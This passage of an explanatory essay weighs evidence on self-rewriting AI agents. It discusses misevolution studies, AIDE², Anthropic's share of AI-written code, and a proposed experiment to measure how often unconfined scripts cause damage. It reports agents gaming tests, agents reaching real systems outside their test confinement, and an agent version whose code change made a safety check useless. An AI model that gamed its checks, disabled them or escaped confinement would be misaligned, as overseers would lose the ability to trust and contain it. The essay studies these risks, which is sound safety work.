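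The result doesn't contradict the studies of misevolution, because the experiments rewarded different behavior. AIDE² kept rewrites whose results held up on hidden data, so an agent gained little by overfitting to the visible score. The agents with memories kept whatever helped them finish tasks, and nothing rewarded them for refusing. The AIDE² experiment also didn't test whether the final agent was more likely to carry out harmful requests.

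### How much code AI writes at the developers

AI companies also use their models to write the software they use to build later models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged production code at over 80% in their June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself*, cited in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). In *Import AI 460* (2026), Clark describes preliminary signs of recursive self-improvement at Anthropic.

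The 80% is the company's own figure, and it measures who wrote the merged code. Merging code means accepting it into the shared code base, so all of it passed some kind of check, but the percentage would be the same whether engineers had read every line or only looked at test results. It also doesn't show how much of the code affects the training or supervision of the next model, where a mistake would matter most.

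An AI system can also pass its tests without doing good work. MINT Research describes a study in which AI systems did research without the engineering failures that most of the people asked had expected. One reviewer still found the experiments bizarre and hard to understand.

### The experiment that is still missing

In 2026, agents under test also reached real systems outside the test environments meant to contain them. An assumption about confinement had failed, but these incidents are not evidence that the agents had modified themselves.

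Gaming of tests and measurable drift are well documented. There is much less evidence of a proved invariant failing after one unchecked step, because few self-rewriting agents have a proved invariant. The Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE², the Infinity Machine and the agents in the misevolution studies had no proved safety property. The version that removed the markers comes closest, since a change to the agent's code made a check useless, but that check had never guaranteed anything.

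The loss of the guarantee follows logically, but an experiment could measure how often ordinary scripts do damage. Researchers could build a payment agent with a proved limit and give it the same invoices twice, once with confined scripts and once with scripts that have all of the agent's permissions. After every script, a separate machine would inspect the agent and its payments for damage. The researchers would also need to plant a few harmful scripts to confirm that the inspection detects them.

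Such an experiment would have to be large. If 1,000 scripts with full permissions all turned out harmless, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 0.3% per script, with 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that ran ten scripts a day would have an even chance of breaking its invariant within about 23 days.
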